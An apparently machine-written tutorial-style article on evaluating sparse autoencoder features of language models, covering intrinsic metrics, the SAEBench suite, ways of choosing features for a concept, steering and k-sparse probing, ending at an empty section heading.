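# Testing sparse autoencoder features on downstream tasks: concept detection and feature ablation

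## Sparse autoencoders and the two ways of scoring them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites these activations, which are the numbers the model computes for a piece of text, as a combination of a few features from a set of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept a person could name, such as French text or a writer's profession. If so, they can check whether the model has represented a concept by looking at one feature, and remove the concept by switching that feature off.

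Intrinsic metrics score a sparse autoencoder by how few features it uses to reconstruct the language model's activations and how accurate the reconstruction is. Computing them requires only the language model and some text. Downstream tasks use the features to solve a problem with a known answer, such as telling French from German, and the score is based on the number of mistakes. The evidence for most published improvements to the method comes from intrinsic metrics, and it is an open question how well those metrics predict usefulness.

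### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, and this list (a vector) is the token's activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every component of a layer reads from that vector and adds its own output to it, a view that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

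$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream vector after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward term processes each token separately. Each layer adds to the stream, so the vector at a middle layer holds much of what the model has computed so far. This makes middle layers a popular place to attach an autoencoder. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, the vector has 2,304 numbers.

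Reading such a vector one number at a time mostly fails. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe that a large language model's neurons, which are the individual numbers in a layer's feed-forward part, seldom match clean features of the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

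Some single neurons are exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search through the Pythia family of research models that found single neurons for French text and for program code. But switching off one French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model and by only 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, so even a neuron that detects a concept well may matter little to a larger model.

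The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues explain that, for word embeddings, one can apply an invertible linear transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, which changes the coordinates but not the model's output. They therefore treat features as directions in activation space. An activation is then a weighted sum of these directions, and each weight gives the strength of one feature.

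Their other explanation is superposition, in which a vector stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Storing features along these directions causes interference, because an active feature looks like a slight activation of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. The interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

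Shi and colleagues consider three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength $t$, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then gives the correct strengths of $t$, 0 and 0. If all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish this from no features being active.

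Whether real language models store features this way is harder to establish. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that proving it would require identifying more features than neurons. Polysemantic neurons alone are not enough evidence, because simply rotating the coordinates also produces them.

### The basic autoencoder

If concepts are directions, and there may be more directions than coordinates, researchers need a method for finding those directions from data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) proposed the sparse autoencoder for this purpose. Training one requires only unlabelled activations and far less computation than training the language model.

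An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$ with one entry per feature, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. In the form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give as standard:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

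The entry $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and the feature fires when $z_j$ is above zero. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_j$, is the feature's direction. The number of features is the autoencoder's width. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the biases $b$ to lower the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty. The penalty is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations, a smooth substitute for the number of features that fire. Each $d_j$ has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_j$ and lengthening every $d_j$ to match.

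An invented example with three numbers shows the arithmetic. Let $x = (1.9,\ 3.0,\ 0.7)$ be the activation on a word in a French recipe. The autoencoder has five features, of which two fire: one for French text, with direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and activation 3, and one for cooking, with direction $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ and activation 1. With a decoder bias of zero the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = 3\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.8,\ 3.0,\ 0.8)$$

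The error term $x - \hat{x} = (0.1,\ 0,\ -0.1)$ is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Its squared length is 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty is $0.01 \times (3+1) = 0.04$, so the loss is $0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06$.

The middle coordinate, 3.0, combines 2.4 from French with 0.6 from cooking, so neither concept can be read from it alone. The two directions also overlap, so the dot product of $x$ with the cooking direction includes a contribution from French and comes to 2.36 instead of 1. The encoder's weights are separate from the decoder's, and training can set them to cancel much of this contribution. In a real case, the vector has 2,304 numbers, the autoencoder may have 65,000 features, and between twenty and a few hundred of them fire on a token.

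The penalty has a side effect. Take a single feature whose correct activation is $a$. The loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ reaches its minimum at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so training settles on a value that is slightly too small. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later designs remove it. Shi and colleagues review the main variants, which differ mostly in how they settle which features fire:

- ReLU: the basic design, with the penalty as above.
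- Gated: one path fixes whether a feature fires and another fixes how strongly, and the penalty falls only on the firing path.
- TopK: there is no sparsity penalty, and only the $k$ largest values on each token survive.
- BatchTopK: the largest values across a whole batch of tokens survive, so the count holds on average and can differ from token to token.
- JumpReLU: each feature has its own learned threshold, and its activation is zero below it.
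- Matryoshka: the features form nested groups, and each group must reconstruct the activation without help from the features outside it, so that general features survive alongside specific ones.

Wide autoencoders also tend to accumulate dead features, which never fire. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90% of features can be dead at large widths, but the TopK recipe, which adds a second loss to revive dead features, kept the share to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. An autoencoder's stated width is therefore an upper limit on the number of features it uses.

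### Scores that need no outside task

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on one token. It is 2 in the French recipe. The simplest measure of reconstruction fidelity is squared error, but its size depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers. For this reason, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an image model, prefers explained variance in its training section.

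 Explained variance divides the error by the total spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the mean every time.

Explained variance treats all parts of the activation alike, whether or not the language model makes use of them. Loss recovered measures the effect on the model itself. The tester runs the model, replaces the activation $x$ by the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, lets the remaining layers finish, and records how well the model predicts the next token. Karvonen and colleagues define the score as

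$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the prediction loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.3 and 12.0. The score is $(3.3 - 12.0)/(3.0 - 12.0)$, or about 0.97. That looks nearly perfect, but only because zeroing an entire activation does so much damage; a rise from 3.0 to 3.3 is a serious setback for a language model. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) prints the raw increase in loss next to the percentage, which guards against misreading it.

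Sparsity trades off against fidelity because reconstruction is easier with more active features. Researchers therefore train several autoencoders at different L0 values and plot fidelity against L0. A new design counts as an advance if its curve lies above the old design's.

Neither number measures whether a person can understand the features. Researchers test that with automated interpretability, which uses a language model in place of a human reader. Karvonen and colleagues use GPT-4o mini. It receives passages on which a feature fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short description of the feature. A language model then receives the description and 14 unmarked passages in shuffled order: two on which the feature fires most strongly, two more drawn with a preference for strong firing, and ten drawn at random. It predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score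 is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 features.

Accuracy on such a mixture has a high baseline. If the feature does not fire on any of the ten random passages, a judge that always answered "none" would be right on 10 of 14, or 71%. A good score also shows only that the description fits the firing pattern. Shi and colleagues note that the network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well.

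### What these scores leave open

The natural test would be to compare the learned features with the true features, the variables that the language model itself uses, but nobody has a list of those. Researchers have worked around this in special settings, such as models trained on board games, where the state of the board is known, or a single grammatical task in GPT-2 whose mechanism earlier work had mapped. Karvonen and colleagues object that the board-game measures do not apply to language models, and that the GPT-2 approach requires new knowledge of each task.

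Without such a list, an autoencoder that explains nothing can have a good sparsity-fidelity curve. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder with infinite width and an L0 of 1, which could in theory reconstruct perfectly. For any finite collection of activations, we can build a similar autoencoder by giving each activation its own feature, whose direction is that activation scaled to length 1. The encoder uses the same directions and keeps only the largest value on each token. That value always belongs to the activation's own direction and equals the activation's length, so the reconstruction is exact, with an L0 of 1, explained variance of 1 and loss recovered of 1. But each feature stands for one token in one text (or for several whose activations point the same way), so the autoencoder is a lookup table with no feature for a concept such as French.

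Principal component analysis, a standard method that re-expresses data along its directions of greatest variance, sits at the opposite extreme. With all its components it also reconstructs perfectly, at an L0 of roughly 2,304 on Gemma-2-2B. Real autoencoders lie far from both extremes, and sparsity and fidelity still have value as measures; Karvonen and colleagues call the curve necessary but not sufficient. The curve cannot show whether a gain in fidelity came from features that match concepts more closely or from features that divide the data more finely.

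### Downstream tasks and the SAEBench suite

A downstream task is one that can be stated and scored without reference to the autoencoder. Examples include identifying which biographies describe nurses and removing the influence of gender from a classifier. People supply the labels, so the lookup table would fail. A feature tied to one token of one biography does not help with other biographies.

The standard yardstick is the dense probe, a linear classifier trained on all dimensions of the model's activations. For a yes-or-no concept it usually takes the form of logistic regression:

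$$P(\text{concept present} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples, and the tester measures accuracy on examples held back from training. A dense probe on Gemma-2-2B has 2,305 fitted numbers per concept. It needs no autoencoder, so its accuracy shows what a user could get without one. The corresponding probe on autoencoder features is the k-sparse probe, which may use only $k$ chosen features.

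A successful dense probe shows that the concept can be read from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that even networks with random, untrained weights make many properties of their input linearly readable. Testing whether the model uses a concept requires intervening and observing what changes.

Such comparisons commonly use SAEBench, a suite built by Karvonen and colleagues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) calls it the de facto standard. SAEBench has eight metrics in four groups, and two of the metrics are the intrinsic scores already described.

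| Group | Metric | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Classify labelled texts with a k-sparse probe |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | Measure how far a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails on words that narrower features have taken over |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Describe a feature with a language model, then predict where it fires |
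| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | Replace the activation by its reconstruction and measure next-token loss |
| Feature disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Ablate features for an unwanted cue in a biased classifier |
| Feature disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablate one class's features and compare the harm to each class's probe |
| Feature disentanglement | RAVEL | Alter one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and check that others stay put |
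| Feature disentanglement | Unlearning | Suppress features tied to hazardous biology and test what knowledge remains |

The metrics came with a collection of over 200 autoencoders, made so that the designs could be compared on equal terms. It covers the six kinds listed earlier plus P-anneal, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. Each kind comes in widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, with six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. The activations come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million parameters. All the autoencoders were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Wider ones took more compute to train, so comparisons across widths hold the data equal but not the compute. For kinds that control sparsity through a penalty, the actual L0 can also differ somewhat from its target, and Karvonen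 and colleagues advise comparing whole ranges of L0 instead of single autoencoders.

They do not combine the eight metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and users want different things. They also concede that the metrics built on labelled concepts test only a fraction of each autoencoder's features. For instance, the original sparse-probing metric has 35 yes-or-no tasks, while an autoencoder can have as many as 65,000 features. The tasks come from five datasets and cover professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Chanin reports that a variant added after publication raises the number of datasets to 113.

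## Choosing the features that stand for a concept

The features of a trained autoencoder are identified only by number. To test whether it has a feature for nurses, a researcher must first find candidates among as many as 65,000 features. Every downstream score depends on this choice as well as on the autoencoder, so a poor score may mean that the autoencoder has no such feature or that the researcher picked the wrong one.

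Searching written descriptions of features requires only the concept's name. The other selection methods require text sorted by concept, and some also require a classifier or a training run for each concept.

### Searching written descriptions

Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts features from many open autoencoders. For each feature, it shows passages that activate it and a description written by a language model. A user can search for "nurse", read the passages for each result and keep the features that fit the concept. It also helps to look at a feature's promoted tokens, the words the model is more likely to output next when the feature is active.

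A language model can also do this reading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe eight candidate features for recognising sentences that contain the phrase "living room". They then asked OpenAI's o1 to rank the descriptions by relevance. It ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature for scientific experiments last.

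Descriptions are often unreliable, though. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search for "Italy" would miss it. The description of the living-room feature was too broad, because the feature does not fire on the French phrase. Its AUC fell from 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 on their French translations.

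### Comparing activations on two sets of text

With labelled examples, a researcher can rank features by their activations and ignore the descriptions. Let $T_1$ be the texts that contain the concept, $T_0$ the texts that do not, and $z_{ij}$ the activation of feature $j$ on text $i$. The mean-difference score is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i \in T_1} z_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i \in T_0} z_{ij}$$

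and the researcher keeps the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores. SAEBench uses this rule for sparse probing because Gurnee and colleagues had found it about as good as more complicated ones. A text has many tokens, so $z_{ij}$ requires a convention. Kantamneni and colleagues use the last token, while Karvonen and colleagues average over all tokens in SAEBench, which gave slightly higher accuracy than taking the maximum.

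Taking absolute values lets in features that fire on the opposite of the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their best single feature for recognising male historical figures fires on references to women. A classifier can use this feature by giving it a negative weight, but ablating it would remove the wrong concept.

Another approach compares how often features fire and ignores how strongly. Let $f_j(D)$ be the share of tokens in a corpus $D$ on which feature $j$ fires. For its unlearning test, SAEBench uses a "forget" corpus about hazardous biology and a "retain" corpus of Wikipedia text, and selects features in two steps:

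1. Discard every feature whose $f_j(\text{retain})$ exceeds a limit of 0.001 or 0.01.
2. Rank the remaining features by $f_j(\text{forget})$ and keep the top 10 or 20.

Each corpus sample has about a million tokens, so the stricter limit allows a feature to fire on up to about a thousand tokens of ordinary text. Ranking by mean difference sets no such limit, so a feature with means of 40 and 38 outranks one with means of 1.5 and 0, even though the first fires heavily on both sets. But the frequency method works only if the corpora differ mainly in the concept. If one consisted of research articles and the other of encyclopaedia entries, a feature for citations would pass both steps.

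No statistical rule for choosing features is best in every case. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four rules for steering, which means adding feature directions to the activations to push the model's output towards a concept. The rules were the mean difference, the difference in firing frequency, the overlap between the features those two select, and mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation reveals about the model's behaviour. When steering the sentiment of Llama-2-7B's output, mutual information did best, with a success rate of 65.6%, and the overlap rule did worst, with 45.1%. On Gemma-2-2B, the overlap rule did best, with 50.0%, and mutual information did worst, with 44.4%.

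### Probe attribution

The mean difference takes no account of a feature's direction, so it can favour a feature that has nothing to do with how a classifier recognises the concept. Probe attribution corrects this. The researcher trains a dense probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ on the labelled activations. Since the reconstruction is a weighted sum of feature directions, the probe's raw score on it (before conversion to a probability) splits into one term per feature plus constants:

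$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = \sum_j z_j\,(d_j \cdot w) + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b$$

Let $\bar{z}_j^{+}$ and $\bar{z}_j^{-}$ be the mean activations of feature $j$ on positive and negative examples. The attribution score that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, use is

$$I_j = (d_j \cdot w)\,(\bar{z}_j^{+} - \bar{z}_j^{-})$$

The constants cancel when we subtract the average for negative texts from the average for positive texts. The attributions of all features therefore add up to the probe's average score on the reconstruction for positive texts minus its average score for negative texts, and $I_j$ is feature $j$'s contribution to that difference.

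Consider three invented features and a probe for nurses' biographies:

| Feature | $d_j \cdot w$ | Mean on nurses | Mean on others | Mean difference | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.15 |

B's direction is closest to the probe's, but B fires almost equally on nurses and other people. On average, it adds 4.5 to the probe's score for a nurse and 4.35 for anyone else. Ablating B would lower all scores by about 4.4. With a fixed threshold, the probe might then classify almost nobody as a nurse, but it would still rank nurses above other people nearly as well as before, so it is right to pass over B. C has the largest mean difference, but its direction hardly affects the probe. A is the only one of the three that both fires more on nurses and moves the probe's score.

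For spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers rank features by the absolute value of $I_j$. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the sign matters, because only features that push towards the target class should count. The formula is exact when the probe reads the same layer that the autoencoder reconstructs. For a probe at a later layer, researchers approximate the effect with gradients, a technique called attribution patching.

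The method does not specify how many features to keep. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues increased the number until scores differed significantly between autoencoders. They needed more features for larger models, and they call the best number an open problem. SAEBench tests six numbers of features from 5 to 500 and reports mainly the results for 20, which is few enough that a person could inspect them by hand.

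### The language-model judge

A feature with a high attribution matters to the probe, but a person might see no connection between the feature and the concept. SCR is based on a procedure called SHIFT, in which a person examines the features that influence a biased classifier and marks the ones that are irrelevant to its task. In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

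The prompt for each feature contains the five passages, out of 10,000 random web texts, on which it fires most strongly, the five tokens it promotes most, and four worked examples. The judge rates how related the feature is to each concept from 0 to 4, and a rating of 1 or more counts as related. The rubric gives a 1 even when no passage is directly about the concept and only single tokens are distantly related to it. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold this low because the judge tended to give related features a 0.

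They also labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt after looking at the disagreements. Their measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. After the revision, kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, against a minimum of 0.4 that they had set. If chance agreement were 50%, these values would correspond to agreement on 72% and 79% of the examples. That is moderate, and agreement on new features may be lower, since the same 60 examples guided the revision.

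The judge's filter made little difference to comparisons between autoencoders. Scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.81 for SHIFT and 0.88 for TPP. An exception was an untrained ReLU autoencoder, which did fairly well without the judge. Karvonen and colleagues suspect it did so because about 9,000 of its features fired on each token, far more than the activation's 2,304 dimensions. SAEBench leaves out the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases.

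### Training a mask over the features

All the methods so far score features one at a time. A trained mask selects a whole set together, and it requires the most supervision. SAEBench uses one for RAVEL, its fact-editing test. Each feature gets a trainable number $\theta_j$, which determines its place in the mask:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_j / T}}$$

The mask value $m_j$ is the degree to which the edit includes feature $j$. During training, the temperature $T$ falls from 1 to 0.0001, which pushes each $m_j$ towards 0 or 1. If $\theta_j = 0.5$, the mask value is 0.62 at $T = 1$ and 0.99 at $T = 0.1$. Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 examples and test it on 3,000 others. They use half of the training examples to train the mask to change the target fact and half to train it to preserve other facts.

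A mask can find combinations of features that a ranking would miss. But training the mask uses the desired outputs of the language model, so a good result reflects this extra supervision as well as the quality of the features.

### Detecting a concept and changing the output

A feature that activates on a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. After the usual normalisation, they multiply a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then compute two scores.

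The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list. For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation on that text. From the listed tokens they take the one that ranks highest in the model's prediction, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compute

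$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the intervention minus $P$ without it.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third, and few features scored high on both. A layer-8 feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up moderately did nothing, and turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

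They then steered with the features and counted how many tokens from a feature's list appeared in each generated text of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant gain. This test favours the output score somewhat, since the test and the score use the same list of tokens.

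AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, avoids this problem by having a language model rate the generated text. Arad and colleagues ran it on 1,000 concept-feature pairs in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
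|---|---|---|
| Features, as AxBench published them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features chosen by AUC on labelled text, as AxBench published them | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Features without a filter, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning on labelled examples | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

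The paper's headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares the filtered result with AxBench's published scores. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered run, the gain is a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average also covers only the features that passed, so concepts whose features failed do not lower it. The filter does help, though, and the second row of the table supports the distinction between features that detect a concept and features that are good for steering, because choosing the best detectors did not improve steering.

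Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why, in general, no statistic based on observed activations and outputs can determine what an intervention will do. Natural text produces only some of the activations that a model could have, and an intervention can push the model outside that range. Two models could therefore behave identically on all the observed texts and still react differently to the intervention.

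Gradients supply the missing information. If $F$ is the log-probability of the answer, the first-order effect of setting feature $j$ to zero is

$$\alpha_j = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t z_{tj}\; d_j \cdot \nabla_t F\right]$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens, $z_{tj}$ is the feature's activation on token $t$ and $\nabla_t F$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to the activation there. It takes one backward pass per prompt. Probe attribution has a similar form, with the probe's weights $w$ in place of the gradient, so it estimates the effect on the probe and may be wrong about the effect on the language model.

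Across four model–autoencoder pairs, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect for 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect, while linear probes did so for 17–35%. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens, which may help explain why the probes scored below 50%. In an example that Guo and colleagues chose afterwards, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

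*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the autoencoder's weights alone partly predict how much steering a feature requires. The predictor is the similarity of the feature's direction to its neighbours', which gave rank correlations of up to −0.546 and AUCs between 0.61 and 0.82. It could be used to screen candidates before running the model, but it is too weak to replace an intervention test.

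### Errors in selection

With so many features, some will match a concept by chance. In an autoencoder with 65,000 features, a test that an unrelated feature passes one time in a thousand would let through about 65 of them. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a physics model, raises this problem for an autoencoder with just 1,024 features, and therefore also rejects candidates whose link to the concept can be explained by other variables. Checking the chosen features on new examples helps too.

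The final score must come from examples that were not used to choose the features. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that researchers can wrongly conclude that autoencoders beat simpler methods if they train classifiers on many autoencoders and report the one with the best test result. They choose the method on validation data and use the test data only afterwards. A related problem weakens one experiment by Liu and colleagues, who kept the 50 top-ranked features, drew another 50 at random from the next 100, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the mixtures steered better than the original top 100, but the best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single result by luck. The winning mixtures would have to be tested again on new prompts.

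The budget $k$ can also distort comparisons between widths. A narrow autoencoder might have one feature for nurses, and a wide one separate features for hospital nurses, nursing students and midwives. With $k = 1$, the wide autoencoder scores lower even if its features together cover the concept just as well. There are several ways to let the number of features vary:

- For its absorption test, SAEBench adds features one at a time and counts each as part of the concept if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.
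- *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, repeatedly adds the feature that best complements those already chosen.
- Liu and colleagues add features whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. This improved steering success in all 24 of their comparisons, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points.

The budget only partly explains the low scores at large widths. Karvonen and colleagues tried budgets of up to 500 features, and SCR still got worse with width for most designs.

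Papers sometimes call a method unsupervised because the autoencoder was trained without labels, even though researchers used labels to choose the feature. The output score of Arad and colleagues needs no labels for the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that features can come close to LoRA on AxBench, but with a supervised pipeline that selects and labels them, so the result supports features combined with supervision. SAEBench's sparse probing also uses 4,000 labelled training texts per task, which could be used to train a dense probe. A fair comparison gives both methods the same labelled examples and counts the ones used to choose the features.

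## Detecting a concept with one feature or a few

After choosing features for a concept, a researcher can test how well they separate texts that contain the concept from texts that do not. The standard test is k-sparse probing, which fits a linear classifier to only k units of the network. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, where they looked for over 100 concepts in the neurons of seven Pythia models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to autoencoder features.

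### Running a k-sparse probe

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect texts with and without the concept, label them, and set some aside for testing.
2. Run each text through the language model and the encoder. This gives an activation $z_{tj}$ for every token $t$ and feature $j$.
3. Pool the tokens, so that each text has one number $\bar{z}_j$ per feature. This can be the mean over all tokens, the maximum, or the value at the last token.
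4. Choose k features using the training texts, usually by mean difference.
5. Fit a logistic regression to those k numbers.
6. Score its predictions on the test texts.

The classifier has the same form as the dense probe, but its inputs are the k pooled activations $\bar{z}_j$, so training fits only k weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$.

Ranking features one by one in step 4 is a shortcut, because the five best individual features may not be the best set of five. An autoencoder with 65,000 features has about $10^{22}$ sets of five, too many to try. Gurnee and colleagues first discarded neurons with a small mean difference. For small k, they then used an exact search. For larger k, they fitted a probe to many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and refitted with fewer and fewer.

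Choosing the texts without the concept (the negatives) matters as much as choosing the texts with it. Suppose the concept is "politician". If all the texts are people's names, a feature for politics in general will do as well as a feature for politicians, because no text mentions politics without naming a politician. If the negatives are random words, a feature for people will also score well, since random words seldom name anyone. A high score only means that the feature distinguishes the positives from the negatives used in the test. Gurnee and colleagues recommend negatives that separate the concept from everything that tends to occur with it.

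### Two versions for autoencoders

Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no datasets on subjects such as sentiment, language, occupation and whether a person is alive. They skipped the selection step and fitted a separate one-feature probe to every feature, then recorded the lowest loss that any feature reached:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log p_i + (1-y)\log(1-p_i)\,\big], \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w z_i + b)}}$$

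The label $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The score is a loss, so lower is better, and a probe that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.693. Probes on single dimensions of GPT-4's residual stream scored 0.600, and probes on autoencoder features scored lower.

In this formula, $z_i$ is the value that the encoder computes before the TopK or ReLU step sets small values to zero. The probe can therefore use differences between texts on which the feature does not fire. A feature could score well on this metric and still not fire on many examples of the concept.

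For GPT-2 small, wider autoencoders generally had a lower probe loss. Increasing the number of active features per token lowered the loss at first and then raised it. For GPT-4, the loss fell as training went on, although the autoencoder was trained without labels. Gao and colleagues nevertheless call the metric "quite noisy" and note that it depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural. If an autoencoder has no feature for one of the 61 concepts, the reason may be that the language model uses different concepts.

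SAEBench follows the six steps more closely. For each of its 35 tasks, Karvonen and colleagues use 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and cut each text to 128 tokens. Before cutting program files, they remove the opening 150 characters, which often contain a licence notice. They use mean pooling, test k = 1, 2 and 5, and report mainly k = 1. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new autoencoder design, reuses this protocol.

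The scores varied little between designs, widths and sparsity levels. All the autoencoders did clearly better than single dimensions of the residual stream, which reached an accuracy of 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At least 20% of the texts in each task are positive. On a task with exactly 20%, always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time, so a baseline of 0.65 suggests that most tasks are closer to an even split.

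Sampling error makes small differences in accuracy between autoencoders hard to interpret. With 1,000 test texts per task, an accuracy of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.013 on one task and 0.002 on the average of 35 tasks. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports single-feature accuracies from about 0.765 to 0.774 for a series of autoencoders, with error margins of up to 0.004. Differences of that size are weak evidence that one autoencoder is better than another. The metric is better for showing that autoencoder features beat raw dimensions than for ranking the autoencoders.

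### Precision, recall and AUC

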